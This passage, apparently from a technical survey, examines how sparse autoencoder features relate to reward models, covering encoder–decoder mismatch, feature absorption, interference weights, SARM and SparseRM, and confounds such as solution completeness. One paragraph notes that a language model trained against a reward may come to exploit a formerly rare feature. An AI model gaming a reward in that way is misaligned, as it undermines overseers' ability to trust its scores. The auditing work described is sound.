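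*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports decoder cosines on the same benchmark. A TopK autoencoder with 20 active units explained 90% of the variance in the activations, but the average best cosine between true and learned features was 0.64. With 100 active units, the figures were 95% and 0.83. Three other designs also had higher cosines with 100 active units than with 20, which fits the finding that too few active units do more harm than too many. However, the designs rank differently here than in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests. Matryoshka autoencoders, which have to reconstruct each input from the first few units as well as from all of them, had the lowest cosines here, between 0.31 and 0.38, but matched the true features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests. The two groups used different training settings, which evidently matter as much as the design.

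## Measurements on autoencoders trained on language models

The true features of a real language model are unknown, but researchers can still measure the angle between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, compare both vectors with the model's vocabulary, and change the feature's activity to see how the output responds. The models in this section predict text and have no reward direction w_r. Measurements on their autoencoders show how much the encoder and decoder vectors differ and how the difference arises, but its effect on a reward score also depends on w_r.

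### The angle between the two vectors

Liu and Deng measured the cosine between each feature's encoder and decoder vectors in published autoencoders for two language models. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the average was about 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees) in most layers and about 0.55 (57 degrees) in the early ones. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the average was well below Gemma's at every depth.

With a random reward direction, the decoder score and the encoder projection would have opposite signs for about 20% of features at a cosine of 0.8 and 31% at 0.55. As with the artificial models, these rates are only a rough guide, but the two measures could still disagree on many features. Anyone with a reward model and its autoencoder can compute the actual rate from the weights.

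### Input tokens and output tokens

A language model stores two vectors for each token. The embedding represents the token when the model reads it, and the unembedding is used to score the token as a possible next word. Liu and Deng multiplied the encoder vectors by the embeddings to find which input tokens should make a feature fire. They also multiplied the normalised decoder vectors by the unembeddings to find which next tokens a feature promotes. The decoder score has the same form as this second product, with w_r in place of a token's unembedding.

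A feature counted as semantic if its top tokens formed a coherent group, with similar spellings and embeddings, and scores concentrated on a few tokens. The table gives the share of semantic features, averaged over all layers.

| Model | Encoder vectors and input tokens | Decoder vectors and output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.9% | 20.8% |

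Liu and Deng set the thresholds at the median of one reference layer, so the percentages are somewhat arbitrary, and their change with depth is more informative. In both Gemma models, the encoder and decoder shares are high in the first and last layers and lower in between. In Llama, the encoder share starts high and is negligible after the first third of the layers, while the decoder share starts near zero and rises to over 50%. Early features in Llama therefore seem to detect input tokens, and late ones to predict output tokens.

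The agreement in Gemma is partly due to Gemma-2 using the same vectors as embeddings and unembeddings. If a feature's encoder and decoder vectors are also similar, the two products must be similar too. Llama has separate embeddings and unembeddings, so the two views can differ.

To test the decoder side, Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 semantic features in each of eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight of Llama. They compared each with a control, a non-semantic feature that had a decoder vector of similar length and fired at the same position in the same text. In 88–100% of the pairs, depending on the layer, ablating the semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than ablating the control did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls.

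Part of this difference comes from the design. The researchers chose the text on which the semantic feature fired most strongly, whereas the control only had to fire there. They matched the lengths of the decoder vectors but not the activities. They also measured the effect on the semantic feature's own top token, which the control had no particular reason to affect. The median change in the whole next-token distribution was also much larger for the semantic features, though the difference in activity could explain some of that. The experiment still confirms that a decoder vector predicts which tokens a feature promotes.

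Some features act by redirecting attention. Liu and Deng used the decoder vectors to predict which features would concentrate the next layer's attention on a few targets. In every layer tested, ablating these features changed the attention pattern more than ablating controls did, by a median ratio of at least 43. In a reward model, such a feature could change what information attention moves from the rest of the response to the last token. At earlier layers, w_r·d_i omits this and other indirect effects.

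### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified a systematic way in which a feature's encoder and decoder vectors come to represent different things. It occurs when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Ideally, each concept would have its own feature, and both would fire on "short". But the autoencoder can activate only the "short" feature on that word if it adds the "starts with S" direction to that feature's decoder vector. The reconstruction is equally good and fewer features fire, so training favours this solution. The researchers call it feature absorption.

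An initial experiment produced absorption in an artificial model with four concepts whose directions were at right angles in 50 dimensions. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When concept B occurred only together with concept A, the feature for A kept the correct decoder vector, but its encoder detected "A without B". The feature for B still fired whenever B was present, but its decoder vector became the sum of the two directions. Hedging, by contrast, had shifted a feature's encoder and decoder vectors in the same way.

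In an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, the researchers found a feature that fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's decoder vector has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier uses to detect "starts with S", about a fifth of the first feature's cosine. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount along that direction. Ablating it reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other feature did. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's decoder vector.

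This cosine has the same form as a decoder score, with the classifier's direction in place of w_r. A ranking by decoder score would therefore put the "short" feature far below the main one, although the two contribute about equally on the tokens where they fire.

We can calculate how absorption affects each reward score using the rewards from the hedging example, where containing a citation (A) raises reward by 0.2 and the citation being invented (B) lowers it by 1. A occurs in 25% of responses and B in 5%, always together with A. Their directions, v_A and v_B, are orthogonal unit vectors. The ideal dictionary uses v_A and v_B as both its encoder and decoder vectors. With absorption, the decoder vectors are v_A and v_A + v_B, and the exact detectors are v_A − v_B and v_B.

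| Score | General feature, ideal | General feature, absorption | Specific feature, ideal | Specific feature, absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder score | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Encoder projection | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Reward slope | 0 | 0.25 | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| Average contribution | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

The general feature's decoder score stays correct, but its encoder projection becomes six times as large because its detector has to tilt away from invented citations, which lower the reward. The feature now fires only on genuine citations, so its slope rises from 0 to 0.25. A label such as "citations" would be misleading because the slope no longer applies to citations in general.

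The specific feature fires on the same responses as before, so its slope doesn't change, but its decoder score now combines the bonus for having a citation with the penalty for inventing it. (If the autoencoder fixes decoder vectors at length 1, the score is −0.57 and the activity is larger in proportion.) The decoder score can also change sign. If citations raised reward by 1.5, the score for invented citations would be +0.5, even though changing a genuine citation into an invented one would still lower the reward by 1.

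Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. Their measure probably underestimates the rate, because it counts a case only if the main features are completely inactive and one other feature has a much larger ablation effect than the rest. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, because by then attention has moved the information about the first letter to another token. Researchers may well put a reward model's autoencoder at a comparable depth.

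*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, avoids this limit. Its absorption test takes the part of an activation that lies along the classifier's direction and checks how much of it the main features account for and whether other features supply the rest. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), this makes the measure more consistent across layers than ablation. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main feature fires on seven of ten cases and other features cover the remaining three, so absorption is 30%. An auditor who added up only the main feature's contributions would miss the concept's reward in those three cases.

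*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still lists absorption among the faults of current autoencoders and notes that the affected features can cover fewer cases over time. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) propose training autoencoders on a single domain so that the dictionary has room for that domain's details. Their autoencoders for medical text explained up to 20% more variance than general ones. This is not evidence that absorption decreased, because explained variance measures reconstruction, which absorption doesn't harm.

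Chanin and colleagues suggest that a difference between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors might help to detect absorption, but note that it can have other causes. The vectors alone can't show which cause is responsible. In the example above, the decoder vectors v_A and v_A + v_B are 45 degrees apart, and two unrelated concepts whose directions happened to overlap by that much would need the same encoder vectors, tilted in the same way. To tell the two cases apart, we need to check on text whether concept A is present whenever the specific feature fires.

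### Features that detect and features that cause

A feature may reliably detect a concept but be useless for producing it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the two abilities separately. They sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and listed the 20 tokens that each feature's decoder vector promotes most.

A feature's input score is the fraction of its most strongly activating tokens that are also on its list. Its output score measures how probable the highest-ranked token on the list becomes when the feature is forced on while the model continues a neutral prompt. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. In the last third the reverse was true, and in the middle both were low. Few features scored high on both.

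One feature in layer 8 fires on words like "primary" and, according to its decoder vector, promotes the same words. Forcing it on didn't make the model write "primary". At high strength, the model repeated "school", as though "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair" but has an input score of zero. Forcing it on at a suitable strength made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

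Late features can have low input scores even when their encoder vectors are close to their decoder vectors. A late activation already contains the model's prediction of the next word, so such a feature can detect the prediction "hair" and fire on whatever word comes before it. This would explain why Arad and colleagues found low input scores in the late layers of Gemma-2-9B, where Liu and Deng found an average cosine of about 0.8.

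Auditors of a reward model could make a related mistake. They would typically label a feature by the texts on which it fires and score it by w_r·d_i. If those texts merely precede or accompany what the feature adds to the activation, the label is wrong even though the score is correct for the decoder vector.

Selecting features by output score improved steering. Keeping only those that scored at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a generated text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. The output score and this count use the same 20 tokens, so the result is partly circular. AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the steered text, is a more independent test.

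| AxBench score, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting the model instead | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, comparing their best scores with those AxBench had reported. Compared with the unfiltered scores in their own rerun, the filtered scores were 1.9 times as high at layer 20 and 1.2 times as high at layer 31. The two unfiltered rows may differ because the test instructions were different or because the judge was unstable. Prompting still worked much better than any of the features.

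Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, later studied four methods that rank features by how differently they fire on examples with and without the desired behaviour. Shi and colleagues' comparison of activity on chosen and rejected responses is a statistic of this kind. Using more of the top-ranked features didn't steadily improve steering. Liu, Wang and Zou also made 32 sets by combining the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from the next 100. Some of these sets did better than the top 100, although with that many draws a few could do so by chance.

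Their remedy provides better evidence. They added features whose decoder vectors resembled those of the highest-ranked features, even if the added features ranked lower. Across two models, four ranking methods and three tasks, steering success rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. The gains are often small, but their consistency suggests that activity statistics miss some features that would affect the output. Liu and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which several features share one concept and only some rank highly.

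### Interference weights

To find how a feature in one layer (the source) affects a feature in a later layer (the target), researchers multiply the source's decoder vector by the target's encoder vector. The product, called a virtual weight, is the change in the target's input per unit of the source's activity. The decoder score is a virtual weight with the reward as its target.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) warn in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that many virtual weights are by-products of superposition. Two features can have a large virtual weight between them because their vectors overlap, even though the model has no use for the connection. They trained a small network to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, twice from different random starting points, and estimated how much each weight reduced the loss. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference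 weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

In another experiment, the features formed two groups that were never active together. Weights between the groups varied more than weights within them, and some were very large and negative. Training does little to shrink a weight between features that are never active together, because the weight never affects the output. A large product of two vectors can therefore be most misleading for pairs of features that never occur together in real text.

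The same thing happens in a trained language model. For *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread), Anthropic researchers trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and expanded it into about 331 million virtual weights. The largest weight from the token "IN" to an output token increases the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect, but it seldom has much effect because other parts of the model outweigh it.

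Raw weights were also misleading for a feature that fires on line breaks. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but the model had a second path from the positions to the feature, and the two inputs added up to a roughly constant amount. Raw weights were not misleading for other features, such as one for Chinese text, whose largest weights pointed to pieces of Chinese characters.

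The correction is to weight each connection by how much it is used. The simplest version multiplies the virtual weight by the source feature's average activity, counting that activity as zero wherever the target feature is inactive. A weight of 2 between features that never fire together then becomes 0, and a weight of 0.3 between features that fire together at strength 1 on a tenth of inputs becomes 0.03. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) applied statistics of this type to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that many pairs of connected features never fired together across millions of tokens.

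For the one-layer model, they used a more exact measure, a weight's effectiveness:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists the amounts the weight adds to the scores of all possible next tokens, and Var_p is the variance of those amounts under the model's predicted probabilities p. The average is over the training text. The result approximates how much removing the weight would change the model's predictions. It is small if the source rarely fires or if the weight affects only tokens that were already very unlikely. For "IN" and "utions", it was about a thousandth of the value for the most effective weights from "IN".

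Removing the 70% of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the model's loss by only 0.01, and removing the lowest 85% raised it by 0.1. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, but some were harmful, because effectiveness measures the size of an effect and not whether it improves the prediction.

### Weighting decoder scores by use

The simple correction adds little for rewards because the head is applied to every response, so the target is always active. Weighting w_r·d_i by the feature's average activity gives only the feature's average contribution to the reward. The effectiveness formula is more useful because we can apply it to choices between two responses.

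Let P be the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the first response, and Δf_i the difference in feature i's activity between the two. The feature adds α_i Δf_i to the difference in reward, where α_i is the decoder score. The formula then becomes

effectiveness of feature i = ½ E[P(1 − P) α_i² (Δf_i)²]

The scores discussed so far don't include the factor P(1 − P). It is 0.25 when the two responses are equally good and 0.0066 when their rewards differ by 5. Suppose a feature fires only on gibberish, whose reward is already about 5 lower because of its other faults. That feature gets 1/38 of the weight of an equally strong feature that fires when the two rewards are nearly equal. Since the formula squares the decoder score, the sign has to come from α_i itself.

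The approximation fails when one feature determines the outcome of the comparison. Suppose a feature lowers the reward of one response by 5, and the two responses would otherwise be tied. The formula gives 0.08, while the exact change in the predicted probabilities, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0.65. Subtracting the contribution and recomputing P is better for features with large contributions.

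In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with the reward direction w_r, and the largest cosine among 16,384 random vectors would be about 0.06. A decoder vector with a cosine in this range may therefore overlap with w_r only by chance.

The effect is still real, since the feature changes the reward when it fires. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. They think it likely that alignment research can mostly ignore these weights, but say that the claim needs serious scrutiny. Reward models give a reason for caution, because a language model trained against the reward may start to write responses on which a formerly rare feature fires often. A weighting based on the old responses would have hidden that feature. Weighted scores describe how a reward model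 treats a given set of responses, so a search for possible exploits should keep the unweighted decoder scores as well.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Some designs remove part of the gap by construction. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) introduced the matched-filter autoencoder, named after a technique for detecting known signals in radio communication. It first applies a learned linear map W_e to the activation and adds an offset. In the new space, each feature has one unit vector, used both to detect the feature and to reconstruct it. A second learned map, W_d, then converts the reconstruction back to the original space.

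In the original activation space, each feature still has two vectors, but if W_d is invertible the same matrix relates them for every feature:

e_i = G d_i, where G = W_eᵀ W_d⁻¹

An ordinary TopK autoencoder can tilt each encoder vector independently, but the matched-filter design allows only the tilts that the shared matrix G produces. It also prevents a feature from entering the top k merely because its encoder vector is long or its individual offset is large.

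This resembles the relation between filters and patterns in brain imaging. A matched filter is optimal only if the noise is equally strong in all directions, so Noroozi and colleagues intended W_e to equalize the variation. If W_e does this exactly for activations with covariance Σ, and W_d reverses it, then G = Σ⁻¹ and each encoder vector is Σ⁻¹d_i, the best linear detector for uncorrelated features with equal variances. But training optimizes for accurate reconstruction, so G need not take this form.

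Tying of this kind doesn't make the two reward scores equal. For example, if d = (0.8, 0.6), w_r = (1, −1), and G multiplies the second entry by 4, the decoder score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, but the encoder vector is (0.8, 2.4) and its projection is −1.6. Because w_r·e_i = (Gᵀw_r)·d_i, the encoder projection is the decoder score for a different reward direction, Gᵀw_r, which is the same for all features. An ordinary autoencoder generally has no such conversion.

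Noroozi and colleagues tested how well small sets of features identify concepts in Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. Their design, which needs no more computation than a TopK autoencoder of the same width, did better than the available autoencoders on SAEBench, but only marginally better on a second benchmark, SAE Probes. The restriction therefore didn't reduce detection in these tests, although the tests don't show whether the decoder vectors are closer to the model's true features.

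A shared vector does not rule out absorption either. Suppose that G leaves vectors unchanged, that one feature has the vector v_A, and that another has v_A + v_B scaled to length 1. When both concepts are present at strength 1, the first feature's reading is 1 and the second's is 1.41. If only one feature may fire, the second fires and the first, more general feature does not, just as with separate encoder vectors. If more features may fire, both could, but the reconstruction would then contain too much of v_A.

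Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, trained an encoder without a decoder. Its units compete to explain each input, and penalties keep them active and different from one another. The units learned prototypes of handwritten digits. A linear classifier using their outputs reached 93.4% accuracy, against 90.3% for a standard autoencoder with twice as many parameters, though Oursland cautions that there were few trials. Applied to a reward model, such a design would still give an encoder projection and a reward slope for each unit, but without decoder vectors there would be no decoder score and no way to split a reward into contributions.

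## Studies that relate feature activity to reward and preference

One way to find the features that matter to a reward model is to compare their activity with the rewards or with people's choices. The resulting scores depend on the encoder and don't require w_r or the decoder vectors. As the formula for the reward slope implies, they also include the effects of other features that fire at the same time. An early example of this approach, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, trained probes on a sparse version of a language model's activations to estimate the feedback signal the model had learned.

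### Activity on chosen and rejected responses

Shi and colleagues trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs of responses from two safety datasets. For each feature, they added up its activity on all the chosen responses (h_i⁺) and on all the rejected ones (h_i⁻), counting only the last token of each sentence. The feature's score is

s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. The constant keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. A feature that fires only on chosen responses scores 0.5 if its total activity is average, but 0.09 if its total is a tenth of the average. The ranking therefore favours common features, and a rare feature with a large effect on reward can end up far down the list.

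The sums also grow with response length. If each chosen response has ten sentences and each rejected one has eight, a feature with average total activity that fires equally at the end of every sentence would score 2/(18 + 18) = 0.06, although it has nothing to do with content.

Shi and colleagues then had the language model GPT-4o rate the top-ranked features for relevance to safety, and kept 32 that got the highest rating. On 500 random features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators over 80% of the time. The features with the highest scores were clearly more relevant to safety than randomly chosen ones.

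The sign of the score is harder to interpret. The top feature, number 1472, has a score of 0.59, so at least 79% of its activity was on chosen responses. Yet GPT-4o described it as a feature for content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. The feature may respond to the topic of harm, which good refusals mention when they decline a request. Feature 11702 has a negative score, but both GPT-4o and a human annotator described it as firing on text about avoiding harm. In one of its examples, the rejected response refuses to explain a move in the video game *Dark Souls* on safety grounds, so the score may be negative because people reject needless refusals. Neither feature's sign shows whether its decoder vector raises or lowers the reward.

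To test whether the features were useful, Shi and colleagues scored each pair by how much more the safe features fired, relative to the unsafe ones, on the chosen response than on the rejected one. They removed the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs and trained new reward models on the rest. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. Removing a random 4% gave 93.0% and 94.3%. Of the five removal rates tested, 4% worked best. At the other rates the smaller model scored between 93.1% and 93.4%, so the typical gain is about one point. Corrupting the labels of the highest-scoring pairs reduced safety accuracy far more than general chat accuracy.

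These results show that the activities identify pairs that matter for learning about safety. They don't show how much reward each feature supplies, because the researchers changed the data and not the features. A small additional test came closer by multiplying the activity of feature 3389, which fires on refusals and calls for peace, by five. This raised the reward of 20 chosen safety responses by an average of 1.04. On 20 chat responses the change was 0.02, as expected if the feature is nearly always inactive there. The decoder vector of this feature seems to raise the reward, but one feature is too few to tell how often the sign of s_i matches the effect.

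### Decoder vectors used as detectors

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the autoencoder's encoder to select features and its decoder to compute the inputs to the reward. It selects the 128 features that fire more often on chosen than on rejected responses by the largest margin, and the 128 with the largest margin in the other direction. It then uses h·d_i, the projection of the activation onto each selected feature's decoder vector, instead of the feature's activity. A small neural network turns the 256 projections into a reward. The language model stays unchanged, so the method trains less than 1% as many parameters as an ordinary reward model.

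The table shows how often reward models built on Gemma-2-9B preferred the right response, depending on what the small network received.

| Input to the network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities of the features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Projections onto selected decoder vectors | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
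| The whole activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker result for activities to sparsity, since only a few of the selected features fire on any one response. A projection is almost never zero, so it carries information even when the feature is inactive. But other features with overlapping decoder vectors also affect the projection, so a response can have a high value on a "refusal" direction without containing a refusal.

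Random directions did about as well as the activities and only 1.4 to 2.9 points worse than the selected decoder vectors. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the activation itself, which a few hundred directions of almost any kind capture fairly well. The network also has a hidden layer, so no single weight gives a feature's influence on the reward.

### A reward model with an encoder inside

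*SparseRM* leaves the activities out of the reward, whereas *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* computes the reward from nothing else. Its design, SARM, starts with a TopK autoencoder trained on the middle layer of a Llama-3 language model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at a time. The researchers then discarded the decoder and all the later layers of the language model, froze the encoder, and attached a new linear head to it:

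r = Σ w_i z_i

Here z_i is the activity of feature i at the last token of the response, the same quantity as f_i above. The head was trained on about 80,000 pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the layers below the encoder were also trained.

The researchers tested SARM on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| SARM from the 8B Llama (4.3B parameters after the cut) | 73.6 |
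| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 71.8 |
| SARM, autoencoder trained on all tokens | 71.5 |
| SARM, random layer in place of the encoder | 68.4 |
| SARM from the 3B Llama (2.7B parameters after the cut) | 64.2 |

SARM's lead over Skywork-Llama-8B comes mostly from Ties, one of the six categories, where each question has several equally good answers. SARM scored 79.6 in that category and Skywork-Llama-8B scored 71.7. SARM scored lower on safety and factuality. Still, the benchmark shows that a reward model can pass everything through sparse features without losing overall accuracy.

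The reward model's score is weak evidence of whether the features are meaningful. A random layer of the same size scored 68.4, more than established reward models such as ArmoRM (66.5). In tests with the 3B Llama, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* reports scores between 62.0 and 63.9 for dictionaries 8 to 32 times as wide as the activation and for 48 to 240 active features. Moving the encoder from layer 14 to layer 10 lowered the score by nine points. The score thus depended far more on the layers below the encoder than on the dictionary's width or the number of active features.

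In another experiment, the researchers used the score of Shi and colleagues on a separate dataset to pick the feature most strongly tied to safe responses, then multiplied its weight w_i by a constant c. Rewards for the chosen responses to safety prompts in RewardBench 2 clearly rose, and the rewards of all other responses hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the features are causally controllable. However, multiplying w_i by c must change the reward by (c − 1)w_i z_i, whatever the feature represents. The experiment does show that the feature fires selectively on a new dataset.

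### What the head's weights mean

In SARM, w_i is exactly how much the reward changes per unit of z_i with the other activities held fixed. It is also a filter, because it is fitted to inputs that are correlated in text, so it has the same problems as other filters.

A model can use a concept even when the weights on the features for that concept are near zero. Suppose that refusing a dangerous request adds one unit of reward and that ten features each fire at strength 1 on every refusal. Any ten weights that add up to 1 give the same rewards. If the weights start out equal, training keeps them equal, at 0.1 each, and each feature would look less important than an unrelated feature with a weight of 0.5. If they start out unequal, some could end up negative.

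A negative weight also doesn't have to mean dislike. Feature 34669, labelled "Risk-taking and consequences", has the most negative weight the researchers list, −0.000885. It fires on warnings to be prepared for the consequences of getting caught. In the examples, these warnings accompany encouragement to steal or to commit identity theft, which is probably what people rejected. The label and weight alone could wrongly suggest that SARM penalises the warnings themselves. A feature can also get a negative weight purely as a suppressor, like the feature for invented citations in the earlier example.

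The researchers argue that adjusting one feature's weight does not affect unrelated preferences because the features are approximately orthogonal. But features with orthogonal decoder vectors can still fire on the same responses, and changing one feature's weight then changes the reward for each of those responses as a whole, including whatever else it contains.

#### Comparison with the decoder score

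The decoder score α_i of an unmodified reward model is a filter in feature space as well, but a more constrained one. It applies a single direction w_r to every decoder vector, so features with similar decoder vectors must have similar scores:

|α_i − α_j| ≤ ‖w_r‖ ‖d_i − d_j‖

For two decoder vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.95, the scores can differ by at most 0.32 times the length of w_r. SARM's head has no such constraint and can give the two features opposite weights. However, SARM has no reconstruction error, and its features account for the whole reward because anything the encoder misses can't affect it. SARM's weights explain only SARM's own reward, so an auditor can't use them to learn what an existing reward model rewards.

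The encoder vectors also play a different part. As long as the same features stay active, SARM reads the activation along the direction Σ w_j e_j, summed over those features. Adding a small amount t of d_i to the activation therefore changes the reward by

t Σ w_j (e_j·d_i)

Adding t d_i to the activation changes the reward by t w_i only if the active detectors don't respond to one another's decoder vectors. Suppose w_i = 1 and e_i·d_i = 1, and one other active feature has a weight of 2 and a detector with e_j·d_i = −0.3. The reward then rises by 0.4t instead of t. In SARM, changing a feature's activity directly can therefore give a different result from steering with its decoder vector, though the two give the same result at the final layer of an ordinary reward model.

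#### Training below a frozen encoder

Freezing the encoder fixes its weights, but what it responds to can still change because the layers below it keep changing. Any change that makes positively weighted features fire more on chosen responses lowers the loss, and no term in the loss keeps the new activations close to those the autoencoder was trained on. A feature that detected calculations before reward training could therefore come to detect well-presented answers in general. The old decoder vectors may also no longer describe how the features appear in the activations.

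The researchers reduce this problem by labelling features from the texts that activate them after reward training. Some of their examples still suggest drift. The same sentence about reusable and modular code is a top example for both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice", two features with large positive weights. A closing offer to answer further questions is a top example for "Ethical considerations". GPT-4o's labels may instead be imprecise, and the researchers warn that features are not guaranteed to match human concepts. Running the same texts through the encoder before and after reward training would show how far each feature had drifted.

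The weights may also be far from the values they would reach with longer training. Three passes through about 80,000 pairs in batches of 512 make roughly 470 updates, and the learning rate was 0.000004. If the head was trained with the Adam training algorithm, which usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, no weight could move much further than 0.0019 in total. The largest weights listed are about half that.

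The weights take time to form a filter. If they all start at zero, every pair has a predicted probability of one half, and the first gradient for w_i is proportional to the average difference in z_i between chosen and rejected responses, which is the same kind of quantity as the numerator of s_i. The weights adjust for features that fire together only later in training. After short training, they may therefore lie somewhere between a simple association and a proper filter, which would help explain why the published weights have the same signs as the features' associations with human preference.

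### Good reasoning or a finished answer

Correlations with reward can also be misleading when the features are easy to interpret. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, looked for features of good reasoning in solutions that language models had written during reinforcement learning. Each solution had a reward between −1 and 3. They labelled 1,000 solutions with rewards of at least 2 as good and 1,000 with rewards of at most 0.5 as bad, and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these solutions.

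Nagilla and colleagues measured how well the two groups of solutions separated using the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, distinct clusters and near 0 for groups that overlap completely. With all the features, the score was 0.005. They then kept only the features that individually separated the groups and used them to draw a two-dimensional map of the solutions, where the score was 0.79. They point out that this score is high partly because they chose the features for their ability to separate the same solutions.

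They next checked how well they could distinguish good solutions from bad ones without using any activations. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random good solution above a random bad one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Information available to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases in the text | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits and answer formatting | 0.83 |
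| Length, a closed reasoning block and a boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions, compared with 69% of the bad ones. From these shares, the box alone would give an AUC of 0.65. All the good solutions closed the reasoning block, compared with 83% of the bad ones. The good solutions were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453.

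Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether the solution is complete. The evidence for a confound is strong, but "mostly" is a slight overstatement, because the figure of 0.70 has an uncertainty of ±0.20 and the word-based classifier did almost as well after they removed the answer formatting. Completeness is clearly part of the difference, and vocabulary contributes something that the three cues don't capture. Completeness is also a good reason for a high reward, since a solution without an answer can hardly be correct, but it would be a mistake to label such features "good reasoning".

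An existing autoencoder for the same model, trained on ordinary text, did not separate the groups. Its silhouette score was 0.012 with all features and 0.02 with the 50 that differed most. The researchers therefore attribute the 0.79 to fitting this collection of solutions. They note that an autoencoder trained on similar solutions not selected by reward would be a better control, because the existing one was trained on different text as well as without the reward.

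### Regressing human choices on features

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) study the human choices that a reward model learns from, rather than the reward model itself. For each pair of responses, they subtract one response's embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning, from the other's. They then train a small autoencoder on these differences, with 32 features, of which about four are active per pair. A feature's value can be positive or negative, depending on which response has more of the property the feature represents.

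For each feature z_j, they fit a separate regression of the choice:

P(first response wins) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ)

Here σ is the logistic function, α is a constant (not a decoder score), and ℓ is the difference in word count. The reported effect is the change in predicted win rate when the first response, rather than the second, has more of the property, with length held fixed.

The features carry information about preferences. Together they predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672 across seven datasets, while a reward model reached 0.766. In 60% of 5,000 cases, a person's written reason for a choice matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

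On LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, refusing the request lowered the win rate by 31 points. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered it by 34 points. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason, because most of that dataset's annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, so people were apparently rejecting irrelevant answers. A reward model trained on this data might still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant.

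#### Length and other correlated features

Holding length fixed removes a confounder, since many features fire more on longer responses, but it can also remove part of a real effect. If people like worked examples, and worked examples make a response longer, some of their appeal goes into γ instead of β_j. The control is also linear, so it can't fully adjust for a preference for medium-length answers.

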